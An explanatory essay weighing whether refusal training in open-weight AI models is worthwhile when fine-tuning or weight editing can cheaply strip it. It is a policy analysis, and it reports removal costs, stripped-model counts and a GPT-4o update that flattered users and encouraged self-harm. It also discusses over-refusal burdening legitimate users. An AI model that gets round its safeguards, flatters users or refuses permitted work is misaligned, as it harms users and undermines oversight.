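# Is refusal training worth doing on open-weight AI models when it can be cheaply removed?

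## Open weights, refusal training and how cheaply it comes off

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and many smaller developers publish such models, most of which are language models. Before release, a developer usually trains the model to refuse requests that the developer judges harmful, such as a request for instructions to make a weapon. Anyone who downloads the model can undo this refusal training, sometimes within minutes. Whether the training is still worth doing depends partly on how models store what they learn and partly on what one expects refusals to achieve.

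### What developers publish

A language model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight, and training adjusts these numbers to improve the network's output. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (NPR, 2026) compares the weights to knobs and dials in a machine. A finished model is essentially a very long list of these numbers. The larger of the two models that OpenAI released in August 2025 has 116.8 billion parameters and fills a file of about 61 gibibytes, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It fits on a single data-center chip, and the smaller model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

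Developers who publish weights mostly keep their training data and code private, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, prefers the term "open-weight" to "open source". Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers and see only the replies, whereas an open-weight model can run entirely on the user's own machine. A hospital can process patient notes without sending them to another company, speakers of a minority language can adapt a model to their language, and researchers can examine the model's internal workings. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the developer, in exchange, can no longer withdraw access, or see or moderate what people do with the model.

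Open-weight models also lose most of the usual protections, which run on the developer's servers. Companies that run closed models use system-level safeguards outside the weights, such as filters on requests and answers, monitoring and account checks. A developer can ship a filter with an open-weight model, but as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, anyone running the model can trivially switch it off. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so its effects are included in every copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call safety training the only mitigation that continues to apply after release, although they also recommend pretraining filtering, which means leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

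### What refusal training changes, and what it leaves alone

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text by processing an enormous amount of it, and picks up facts, languages and ways of solving problems along the way. This is the expensive stage, taking weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialized chips or more. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train its larger open-weight model. The result of pretraining, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives and does not yet behave like an assistant.

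In post-training, developers show the model sample answers to imitate, or let it produce its own answers and reward the good ones. Refusal training is the part of this stage in which developers include harmful requests and train the model to decline them. During post-training, OpenAI taught its open-weight models to refuse such requests, reason step by step and use tools.

Refusal training doesn't require a model to forget anything, so a model that learned chemistry in pretraining still has that knowledge after it learns to decline questions about explosives. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, distinguishes between whether a model has dangerous knowledge and whether it tends to provide that knowledge when asked. Casper and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining,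 and that this knowledge is hard to remove with later training.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from OpenAI. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers trained their own model further to make it comply. Its refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. This suggests that the model's refusals and knowledge were not tightly linked.

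Researchers call the general idea the shallow alignment hypothesis, and it remains unproven. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, finds the evidence compatible with it in selected models and settings, but warns against concluding that post-training affects only style or that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end. *Guardrails Under Test* also reports that models with their refusals removed sometimes perform measurably worse than the originals. Still, the hypothesis holds up well as a first approximation. Refusal training changes a model's outputs far more than the knowledge stored in it, so reversing it means undoing only a small part of the developer's work.

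### The cost of removal

Stripping here means any modification of a model's weights meant to remove its refusals. A stripped model is a copy modified in this way, and an intact model is one unchanged since its developer released it. There are two broad ways to strip a model, which are training it further to comply and editing its weights directly without training.

Refusal training has been cheap to remove since at least 2023. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 and used a single graphics processor to cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter Meta model to about 1 percent. The main change since then is that removal takes less skill. NPR reports that it used to take time and deep expertise, and that software now automates much of the work.

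In May 2026 the Financial Times tested removing safeguards from open-weight models with Alice (formerly ActiveFence), which describes itself in its *AI Security Reference* as an enterprise AI security company. The newspaper reported, in an article that also ran in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), that removing the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 took less than ten minutes and required no specialist hardware. The modified copy then responded on topics that the original had refused to discuss. A modified version of Google's Gemma 3 also produced harmful material in the tests.

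Google replied that the technique was "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that its open models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch. Meta declined to comment. A person close to the company said that it assesses what its models can do before releasing them, and holds back any version that it considers a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. A code-hosting company that the newspaper approached said that it prohibits content directly supporting unlawful attacks, but allows source code that someone could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and benefits the security community. (Alice had not told the companies about its findings before sharing them with the newspaper.)

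Google's statement and the account of Meta's policy both cited checks made before release, and neither relied on refusals surviving. Such checks are meant to estimate how much harm the model could do if someone removed its refusal training.

The newspaper tested only a few models, so its trial doesn't show how widespread the problem is, and Alice sells protection against the danger it helped to demonstrate. But the result agrees with broader work. A team led by the University of Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and was able to tamper with all of them, according to the university's announcement, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* (2026). Developers acknowledge this too. When Thinking Machines explained the release of its own models in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), it wrote that refusal behavior "cannot be treated as a durable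 safeguard".

Refusal training is harder to remove from larger models. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise just to run and retrain, so only a well-equipped group is likely to be the first to remove refusals from such a model. *Guardrails Under Test* treats this as a logistical problem more than a safety property, and mentions that refusals have already been removed from a model with a trillion parameters.

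Researchers have also removed protections from closed models, because some developers let customers retrain a model through the developer's own servers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which reviews these experiments, removal is far cheaper when the weights are public. Removal is also irreversible in that case, which matters at least as much as the price.

### No recall, and one stripping is enough

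In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this episode with the company's larger open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written. OpenAI could not have taken that release back. In the model card, the company acknowledges that once the weights are released, determined attackers could remove the refusals and it would have no way to add mitigations or revoke access.

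Hosting platforms can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Takedowns don't affect copies that people have already stored or uploaded elsewhere. These copies can also cross national borders, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing open-weight misuse a shared international interest.

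Refusal training is at a particular disadvantage in open-weight models because a release can't be undone. A developer can retrain a closed model each time someone finds a new way around its refusals, but the refusals in released weights have to withstand every removal method invented afterwards. The developer can put better refusal training into the next model or into an update, though users are free to ignore the update.

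People who want a stripped model also don't each have to make one. Tse and colleagues sort the people who handle open-weight models into four tiers: ordinary users who do not modify weights, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. They argue that the interaction between the tiers matters more than any one of them, because a capable team can strip a model and release the result for ordinary users to download and run. People already share thousands of such copies. If stripping a model costs $200, as it did in 2023, and a thousand people download the copy, the cost is 20 cents per person, and only the person who made the copy needs to know how to modify a model.

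The price of stripping refusals from a model is therefore a poor measure of how much they hinder misuse. A casual misuser, who would accept harmful help if offered it but will put in little effort to get it, has to learn that stripped models exist, find one that works, and get it running on suitable hardware. These steps may be easy, but they still take some effort, and the person may already have an intact model open. The same steps hardly hinder a determined misuser, who will use time, money or skill to get harmful help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. Shared copies of stripped models remove much of the need for skill, but only evidence about what people actually do can show how much a lack of incentive holds them back.

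### Worth doing for whom, against what, and compared with what

Because refusal training can be removed cheaply, it is fairly clear that refusals will not keep a model's knowledge from a determined misuser who has the means to run the model. People who argue about whether refusal training is worth doing often draw their conclusion directly from this, and conflate several questions in the process.

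Whether refusal training is worth doing depends partly on who benefits. The developer pays for the training, and may want it to protect its reputation or because business customers prefer a model that behaves predictably in their products. Default users, who use the intact model directly or inside a product and don't want to alter it, get whatever protection refusals offer, but they also get over-refusal, where the model declines legitimate requests. The public has an interest in preventing harm to third parties, most of whom never use the model. A measure can be worth the money for the developer and do little for the public, or the reverse.

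Whether refusal training is worth doing also depends on the harm. A group planning a chemical attack can be expected to look for a model with its refusals removed. A teenager who asks about methods of self-harm is using whatever model is at hand, and if that model still has its refusal training, its reply may matter a good deal. Developers already test for such cases separately. Thinking Machines had one outside organization test its model for dangerous weapons and hacking capabilities, and another test how it handles suicide, eating disorders and child safety. The ease of removing refusals matters a lot for the attack and perhaps not at all for the teenager, so a single measure of how well refusals work would be of little use in judging either case.

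Whether refusal training is worth doing also depends on what it is compared with. Compared with having no refusals at all, it can be worthwhile even if it stops only a modest number of people, provided the cost is also modest. Comparing it with another safeguard that would take the same money and staff time is a much more demanding test. Marginal risk, the usual measure of a new release's danger, is the amount the release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. Uplift is a related measure for a single answer, and means what the model adds to what a person could have done with ordinary public sources. If equally capable models with their refusals removed are already in circulation, one more developer's refusals do little to limit what people can get. But every developer can use this reasoning in turn, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that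 small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one.

Supporters of refusal training hold that it deters casual misuse and protects ordinary users, even though a determined person can get around it. Some critics regard it as security theater, which makes people feel safer without making them much safer, and would put the effort into other safeguards. Others object to refusals even when they work, because they burden legitimate users and, as the developer of one program for removing refusals complained to NPR, leave a very small number of companies to decide what is acceptable.

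## The case for refusal training: casual misuse and default users

Defenders of refusal training mostly accept that a determined misuser can remove it, but they make two arguments for its value with everyone else. The first is deterrence of people who want harmful help but might give up if a model refuses. The second is default protection for people who don't intend harm, such as children, people in crisis and companies that build products on the model.

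The distinction matters because a fact that weakens one argument may not weaken the other. If models with their refusals removed are easy to find, for example, refusal training will deter fewer people, but it will protect a child using a homework app just as well.

### The deterrence argument

The deterrence argument has five premises:

- Most people who use an open-weight model run the intact version.
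- Much misuse is impulsive or takes little effort.
- A refusal makes some of these casual misusers stop.
- Those who stop do not all find an equally good substitute.
- The training is cheap for a developer that already does it for a closed model.

Apart from the cost, these are all proportions, so they multiply. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people would accept harmful help from an open-weight model in a given year. If 80 percent of them use an intact model, half of those are casual misusers, a quarter of the casual misusers stop asking when the model refuses, and half of the people who stop find nothing as good elsewhere, then refusals keep 500 people, or 5 percent, from getting the help they wanted. None of the proportions has to be high for refusals to do some good, but if any one of them is close to zero, the benefit will be too.

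### Who runs into a refusal

Most users of open-weight models probably run them with refusal training intact. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet gains nothing from removing it, and many people use open-weight models inside products that someone else built. Models with their refusals removed aren't rare, though. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), which proposes a way to make refusals harder to remove, cites an audit that found more than 8,600 modified models with tens of millions of downloads.

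The more serious problem with counting users in general is that people who want harmful help have a reason to seek out a model with its refusals removed, so they are probably less likely than other users to be using one that still refuses. Supporters can reply that casual misusers usually haven't prepared anything. Someone who decides late at night to frighten a former partner will probably type the request into whatever assistant is already open. That seems right, but it only covers unplanned misuse, so the strength of the reply depends heavily on how common unplanned misuse is.

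Casual misuse may well be very common, since threatening messages, fake reviews, sexual stories about a classmate and small frauds all take little preparation. The expectation in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that many users won't remove safeguards also supports this view, but it is expert judgment rather than measurement.

A critic can accept all of this and still object that the worst misuse is planned. Someone willing to spend months on a weapon will also spend an afternoon finding a model with its refusals removed. Refusals might therefore stop a fair share of misusers but prevent only a small share of the damage.

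Supporters can answer that common harms still hurt people, and that a serious plan may begin as an idle question from someone who could still lose interest. The first point is sound, but the second is more speculative because it assumes that a refusal at that stage discourages people rather than just sending them elsewhere.

### What people do after a refusal

Refusals can deter people only if the unmodified model refuses reliably, and an open-weight model can do this about as well as a closed one. OpenAI compared its two open-weight models with o4-mini, one of its closed models at the time. On a standard set of disallowed requests, both generally scored within one or two points of o4-mini. On a harder set of realistic multi-turn conversations, they tended to do significantly better, although the smaller model did worse on requests about violence and illegal activity. Both also resisted known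 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, about as well as o4-mini.

These tests measure what the model answers, but deterrence depends on what the person does after a refusal. Many people will try again by rewording the request or claiming to be writing a novel. But each attempt takes effort, and casual misusers are by definition unwilling to make much. Research on suicide and crime prevention suggests that even small obstacles can deter people, though it is unclear how well this applies to chatbots.

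A person who gives up on one model can try another, use a search engine or download a copy with the refusal training removed. This displacement is probably the biggest weakness in the deterrence argument. More than half of the modified models in the audit came in a format suited to consumer hardware. People have also trained open-weight models specifically for harmful tasks, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

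OpenAI defended the release of its models by arguing that they were unlikely to advance what open-weight models can do in biology, because on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. If so, a person whom OpenAI's model refuses could try another model with similar capabilities.

Supporters can reply that a substitute cancels the benefit only if it is equally good. A stripped model that fits on a laptop may be much weaker than the one inside a commercial product. A search engine returns pages to read, whereas a model would have written the threatening message. Switching also takes time, and an impulse can pass. *Decoy Direction Optimization* defends its method on similar grounds. Determined adversaries can still get past it, but it makes the easiest and most common ways to strip a model harder. One of the harms it cites is the use of stripped models to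 groom or coerce children.

Refusals can also increase harm by pushing people to switch models. Someone who installs a model with its refusal training removed after a single refusal now has a model that will help with later harmful ideas too. Deterrence therefore has to be judged by the harm prevented when people stop altogether, minus the extra harm done by those who switch.

### What the training costs the developer

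Large developers can reuse much of their work on closed models. OpenAI trained its open-weight models with techniques similar to those behind o3, one of its closed models, and screened their pretraining data with filters it had built for GPT-4o. Google puts its Gemma 4 models through the same safety evaluations as its closed Gemini models, according to its model card *Gemma 4 31B*.

Refusal training isn't free, however. According to Meta's model card for Llama 4, included in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, Meta paid vendors for human-written training data, which it combined with synthetic data. Meta also built classifiers to select good examples and brought in specialists to probe the model for weaknesses.

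The premise that refusal training is cheap is much weaker for a small developer who has no closed model and so can't spread the cost over two products. Such a developer can borrow from others to some extent, since Meta shares recipes and safety tools along with its weights. The premise also leaves out the burden on users when a model declines legitimate requests, which grows with the number of users however cheap the training was.

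Refusal training probably costs a company like OpenAI or Google relatively little, which weakens the suggestion that such a company should drop it and spend the money on something better.

### Default protection

Refusal training still protects users who leave it in place, even if it is easy to remove. This protection doesn't depend on how people respond to obstacles, because these users aren't trying to get around anything. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK government's AI Security Institute makes a similar point about filters and other add-ons that developers release alongside open-weight models. Users can trivially disable these, but the institute still considers them useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and as ready-made safeguards for companies to build into products.

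Refusals may be more useful than filters in one respect, because a company gets them without installing anything. A company that installs good filters may get little extra protection from refusals, so this default protection is most useful in products built by the least careful developers.

Companies also need protection from some of their own customers. Meta says of Llama 3.1 that it wants to help developers guard against adversarial users. Someone who attacks a shop's chatbot can send it messages but can't remove the refusal training, because the weights are on a server the attacker doesn't control. The refusals therefore work much as they would in a closed model. The attacker can still run a stripped model at home, but its output won't embarrass the shop because it won't come from the shop's chatbot.

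This protection has gaps. OpenAI trained its open-weight models to prioritize a company's instructions over those of its customers, but found that they generally did this less well than o4-mini. A company using these models may therefore have less success blocking jailbreaks with its own instructions.

OpenAI also decided not to train the models' written reasoning directly, so that researchers and companies could monitor it for signs of misbehavior. The reasoning can include language that doesn't meet OpenAI's safety standards, and the company tells developers to filter or summarize it before showing it to users.

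Many companies choose an open-weight model because they can customize it, but further training can weaken its refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites research showing that this can happen even when the new training data is harmless. A bank that trains a model on its own customer service records could unintentionally lose some of the refusals and might not notice. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues that restricting access to open-weight models may undermine safety, lists repeat testing after modification among the possible remedies. A careless company may skip this testing, and its customers are the people who most need the protection.

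A curt refusal may leave someone in crisis worse off than a kind reply that points them to help, so for people in crisis the quality of the response matters more than the refusal rate. Developers can also train for quality, but a test that only counts refusals won't measure it.

### What developers say the training is for

Developers' statements support the case for protecting default users more clearly than the case for deterring misuse. OpenAI concedes that attackers could remove its models' refusals, but it trained the models to follow its safety policies by default. It also warns companies that they may need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products.

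OpenAI addressed the risk from attackers by testing a version of the larger model that it had stripped of refusals and trained to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. An internal advisory group concluded that even this version stayed below the level the company classes as "High" capability, so OpenAI's case for releasing the model didn't depend on the refusals surviving.

*Gemma* (2024), the technical report on Google's first Gemma models, makes almost the same distinction. Google could not stop bad actors from training the models further for malicious purposes, and said that stronger protections would need more research. It also wanted to protect developers and their users from unintended behavior, such as toxic language, discrimination, invented facts and leaks of personal information. Filters can reduce these risks in a closed model, but Gemma had none, so Google relied on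 filtering the training data and on safety testing before release.

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) likewise presents the safety work as a way to reduce risks to the model's users. It adds that Google had not yet received any reports of malicious use. That is weak evidence that little misuse was happening, since Google can't see most of what people do with the model.

Google's statements about Gemma 4, released in 2026, follow the same pattern. The safety policies in the model card aim to prevent content that sexually exploits children, promotes suicide, gives instructions for dangerous activities, or encourages hatred or violence. Google tested the models without filters and reports minimal violations and few unjustified refusals. It leaves companies to add safeguards suited to their products. On deliberate misuse, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) mentions technical limitations,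 developer education and guidelines for responsible use, which are fairly modest defenses against someone who intends harm.

Meta is the most explicit about its priorities. In the Llama 4 card that Microsoft reproduces, the "primary objective" of safety training is to offer developers a safe, powerful, ready-to-use model that reduces their work. A further benefit is that researchers can study how robust the training is. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* similarly describes a default safety configuration for Llama 3.1 that developers can customize.

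Deterrence does appear in the Llama 4 card, where Meta lists protecting the community against misuse as one of three aims of its overall release strategy. (Llama 4 is no longer Meta's newest open-weight model. The company released another in October 2026, as it announced in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).)

Meta's decisions about Llama 2 in 2023 are consistent with this view. It released chat models trained to refuse, along with base models that had no refusal training, and held back a 34-billion-parameter version over safety concerns. Releasing the base models would have made little sense if Meta had meant refusals to keep the model's knowledge from attackers. Its decisions make more sense if it wanted ordinary users to have a chat model that behaved well by default, and was happy for technical users to change it. On this reading,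 Meta didn't intend the refusal training to withstand modifications like the experiment that removed Llama 2's refusals for under $200.

This is a fair defense of the engineers, but it does little to justify the release, because the public bears the risk of a model stripped of its refusals whatever the developer intended. Developers also have an obvious interest in describing the purpose of their safety work as something it can achieve. Their statements are good evidence that they don't expect refusals to stop determined misusers, but poor evidence of how many casual misusers refusals deter, because developers can't observe people who give up on a model running on their own machines.

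### Refusals as a norm, and stripping as evidence of intent

Supporters also argue that refusals can change attitudes even when they don't make users give up immediately. A refusal signals that the request is out of bounds, and a person who is refused by every mainstream assistant may come to take that more seriously. Refusal training could also influence developers, because if most of them do it, a developer that doesn't has to explain why.

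The signal is weaker for open-weight models, because developers openly invite people to modify them. Google released Gemma 4 under the permissive Apache 2.0 license and promised users "complete control" over their models in its launch announcement, *Gemma 4*. The terms for the first Gemma models prohibited certain uses, though Google admitted that these terms could not stop bad actors.

A developer can't easily tell people that they may change anything they like about a model and also that its refusals express a serious social rule. Still, refusals reach people who have never read the license, including most people who use the model through an app. A norm also needs some agreement about what it forbids. It is easy to agree that a model should refuse to give instructions for poisoning someone, but refusing a crude joke may only teach people to ignore refusals.

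Another argument is that refusal training makes it easier to assign blame. If an intact model would have refused, a person who used a stripped one to commit a crime had to take a deliberate step first, and can't easily claim that the idea came from the model. Refusal training would then have some value even when someone removes it, because removing it leaves evidence of what the person intended.

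The strength of that evidence depends on how many people use stripped models for innocent reasons. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 has harmful intentions, and half of these people use a stripped model, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. Harmful users would then be ten times as likely to use a stripped model. But among 100,000 users, 50 harmful users and 4,995 innocent ones would use one, so about 99 percent of the people using stripped models would be innocent.

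These numbers are also invented, but the conclusion holds whenever harmful intent is rare. Possession of a stripped model is a bad reason to suspect someone. It could still matter in court alongside other evidence, such as a purchase of chemicals or a written threat. It would probably count more against someone who stripped the model themselves than against someone who downloaded one already stripped.

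Whether a model was modified may come to matter more in deciding who is legally responsible for harm. *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists product liability for those who deploy modified models, under the European Union's Directive 2024/2853, as one response to the removal of safeguards. Product liability depends on whether a product was defective, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone meant harm. Refusal training could give courts a baseline, because it is easier to show that a change made the product more dangerous if the intact model refused and the modified one didn't.

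The same reasoning may not protect developers who released a model that refused, even if someone else removed the refusals. A developer that warned in its model card that attackers could remove the refusals can hardly call the removal unforeseeable, and a court could ask what else it did to prevent the harm.

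## The case against: security theater and false assurance

Critics who call refusal training on open-weight models security theater accept that an unmodified model refuses harmful requests, but doubt that its refusals do much to prevent the harms that worry people most. They often add that published refusal rates may mislead readers, and that developers could have put the effort into safeguards that last.

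### What makes something theater

The security technologist Bruce Schneier coined the term "security theater", and in *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) he defined it as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". His example was a hospital that put electronic ankle bracelets on newborns, which set off an alarm if someone carried a baby out of the maternity ward. The United States had seen about 233 infant abductions in 22 years, or about 1 for every 375,000 births, while 1 in 145 babies died in infancy. The bracelets could hardly make babies much safer when the risk of abduction was already so small, and Schneier thought hospitals used them mainly to reassure mothers.

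Bruce Schneier had regularly dismissed security theater as a waste, but he partly changed his mind. When people feel less safe than they are, cheap reassurance brings their feelings closer to the facts. Sealed packaging for medicines became common after widely reported poisonings in the 1980s. A poisoner with a syringe can get through a seal, but the public's fear was far out of proportion to the tiny danger. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, a commentary on this change of mind, adds that many people would not have flown without the pre-2001 airport checkpoints, even though hijackings remained possible. Schneier still thought most security theater was a bad bargain, especially when politicians and companies use it to avoid the hard work of making people safer.

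To call refusal training security theater, critics must show that refusals do little to reduce harm and that they make people feel safer than the facts justify. Schneier's definition also refers to what a measure is designed to do, which is hard to establish here because developers mostly say they train refusals to protect default users. But critics don't really need to prove intent, since a measure can mislead people unintentionally.

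It is hard to say whether Schneier's defense of theater applies to AI. A hospital can look up how often babies are abducted, but nobody has a comparable figure for serious attacks using open-weight models, so it is unclear whether the public worries about them too much or too little. Schneier also argued that theater protects against lawsuits, because juries respond to feelings as well as facts. Refusal training may protect developers in the same way, though this does nothing for the public.

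His packaging example can also be used against the critics. A seal may well stop someone who would have opened a bottle on impulse, even though it won't stop a poisoner with a syringe. Whether the seal counts as theater depends on which of the two one is worried about.

### Determined misusers and the gravest harms

The argument against refusal training is that it doesn't prevent the gravest harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The determined misusers who cause these harms can remove a model's refusals or download a copy with the refusals already removed. Developers still report how often their models refuse, which reassures regulators and the public. Refusal training also takes effort away from safeguards that an attacker would find harder to remove. Different critics make different parts of this argument.

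*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post from February 2026, argues that safeguards trained into open models offer "little to no defense", because many developers include few of them and the rest are easy to remove. The post counts open source software among humanity's most valuable public goods, but it criticizes prominent forecasts of AI's dangers for leaving out open models. It includes among these an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whose proposed defenses mostly work only if the developer controls the weights.

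The people behind the gravest attacks are likely to be determined, even if many of them aren't skilled. In a passage quoted in the post, Amodei expects most individual attackers to be disturbed people who behave unpredictably, and thinks the unskilled ones might gain the most from AI. A small obstacle might put off someone like that. But as the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI safety is not a model property*, a would-be bioterrorist still has to obtain materials, do difficult laboratory work and spread the result. Anyone who could manage all of that could probably also find a model with its refusal training removed.

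NPR reported in May 2026 that one hosting platform listed more than 6,000 models with their refusal training removed, up from about 600 in 2024. Some of them perform worse than the originals, and according to CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, removal is an uncertain process for the largest models. These drawbacks could matter in work where one small mistake ruins months of effort, but for most purposes a slightly worse answer is still more useful than a refusal.

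Refusals therefore probably do little against the gravest harms, but even a small effect could be valuable if the harms are large enough. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* considers models that would significantly help amateurs, and estimates that releasing their weights would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. This figure is an average over possible outcomes, so a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people would be enough to produce it. If refusals prevented 1 in 100 of those deaths, they would save 1,000 lives a year, a large benefit from a measure that takes little effort. A critic could reply that withholding the models would save all 100,000. The estimate is a personal judgment, so it is weak evidence for either side, but it shows why those who most fear these attacks have reason to want more than refusals.

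This part of the argument doesn't apply to lesser harms, so the same refusal training could be security theater against a terrorist and still protect a teenager who asks about self-harm.

### What the model cannot know

Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection would apply even if nobody could remove refusals. They argue that whether a request is harmful usually depends on facts that the model doesn't have. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary email that asks someone to click on a link or open an attachment. The malicious part is in the webpage or attachment, which the model never sees. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to stop it from writing emails at all, including legitimate marketing.

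Narayanan and Kapoor see the same problem with disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarize true news stories, and a propagandist could add misleading context afterwards. They cite research suggesting that true but misleading content did 50 times as much as false content to increase vaccine hesitancy on social media.

The objection applies to closed models too, but for open-weight models it limits what tamper resistance can achieve. Tamper resistance measures how much effort a safeguard withstands from someone who can modify the weights. Researchers could improve it greatly without stopping a misuser who leaves the model intact and doesn't reveal the purpose of each request. The person running an open-weight model also decides what information it receives.

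But casual misusers often reveal their purpose. Someone who asks for a message that will frighten a former partner has given the model enough reason to decline. Hiding the purpose isn't hard, but it takes some thought, so this objection, like the argument that refusal training can be stripped out, is weaker when applied to casual misusers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children, and say that training models to refuse such requests is important. In a footnote they add that refusing to generate any nudity can be a worthwhile trade, and that developers can try to enforce this in the model, "at least for closed models". In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works against child sexual abuse imagery,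 which found that offenders prefer open models because they run offline with little or no moderation. This finding is about image generators and may not apply equally to language models, but it suggests that even where the case for refusing is clearest, determined offenders choose models whose developers can't enforce a refusal.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* argues that safety has to be much broader than the model, but it says explicitly that aligning models isn't useless. Cullen's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two positions seem closer than their titles imply.

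Their later work is similar. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call training against misuse extremely brittle and doubt that anyone can fix it. They also credit alignment with reducing harmful and biased outputs and helping make language models commercially usable, and say it can create "friction against casual threat actors". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe alignment as one of a broad set of defenses. They want the central one to be society's resilience, its capacity to withstand and recover from harm. These critics would rely on refusals much less but don't propose dropping them.

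### False assurance

A refusal rate describes a model only while its refusal training is intact. The rate for Meta's Llama 2 did not predict how the model behaved after researchers removed that training in 2023. If a regulator treats a high refusal rate as evidence that a release is safe, the rate is misleading even if it is accurate.

Developers used to do little to prevent this mistake. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, a post about that experiment, criticizes Meta's paper on the model for describing its safety training without discussing the possibility that someone would reverse it. That criticism applies less to some leading developers now. OpenAI and Thinking Machines have warned in writing that people can remove their models' refusals, and OpenAI also tested a version of its model with refusals removed before release.

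Other developers are less consistent. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of OpenAI's release without presenting comparable tests. They argue that without a shared release standard, the public can only take developers at their word. They say this is partly true even of OpenAI, which judged its test results against its own framework without outside oversight. Casper and his coauthors reviewed what developers had reported about popular recent open-weight models, and he told his audience that it included little consistent or detailed information about safety work.

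Narayanan and Kapoor think people keep treating safety as a property of models because it would be convenient if it were true. A company could establish that a model was safe enough to release, and would be liable only if the model failed to behave as promised. They also argue that developers have a stronger incentive to look for problems they can fix than for ones they can't. If a model gives dangerous answers in a test, the developer can train it to refuse and avoid bad press. But if the test shows that the model is useful to hackers in ways that refusals can't prevent, the developer has to admit that it is knowingly releasing such a model, and might prefer not to have run the test.

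These are good reasons to expect refusal rates to mislead people, but the critics offer very little evidence of what regulators or the public actually believe. People who advise governments seem to understand the problem, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* openly discusses the removal of safeguards. A legislator without technical staff, or a company choosing a model for its customer service, may well know less.

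False assurance also does harm only if it changes what someone does. It might lead a government to put off spending on biosecurity, or a company to skip a filter it would otherwise have installed. It might also lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back, although the largest developers now say they base this decision on tests of what the model can do.

Even if false assurance is a serious problem, it is mostly an argument for better reporting. A developer could publish the intact model's refusal rate alongside test results from a copy with the refusal training removed. Casper notes that testers need access to the weights to run such tests properly, and that developers have been slow to adopt them. Releasing models without refusal training would also correct any false sense of security, but partly by making the models more dangerous.

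### Diverted effort

The complaint about wasted effort requires refusal training and more durable safeguards to compete for the same resources. Computing power is an unlikely candidate. Casper and colleagues describe a method of pretraining filtering that took less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the model. For a training run as large as the one for OpenAI's bigger open-weight model, 1 percent would be 21,000 chip-hours out of 2.1 million. A company that can afford such a run doesn't have to give up refusal training to pay for the filtering, and OpenAI did both. (The method also discarded many harmless documents, which is a real cost, but has nothing to do with refusals.)

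Skilled staff may be harder to find than chips. People who can recognize dangerous material could work on either the filters or the refusals, and filtering is difficult to get right because mistakes may not show up until the end of a long training run. A small developer with a few safety staff may have to choose between the two, but a large one probably doesn't. A developer that adds hardly any safeguards has no effort to redirect.

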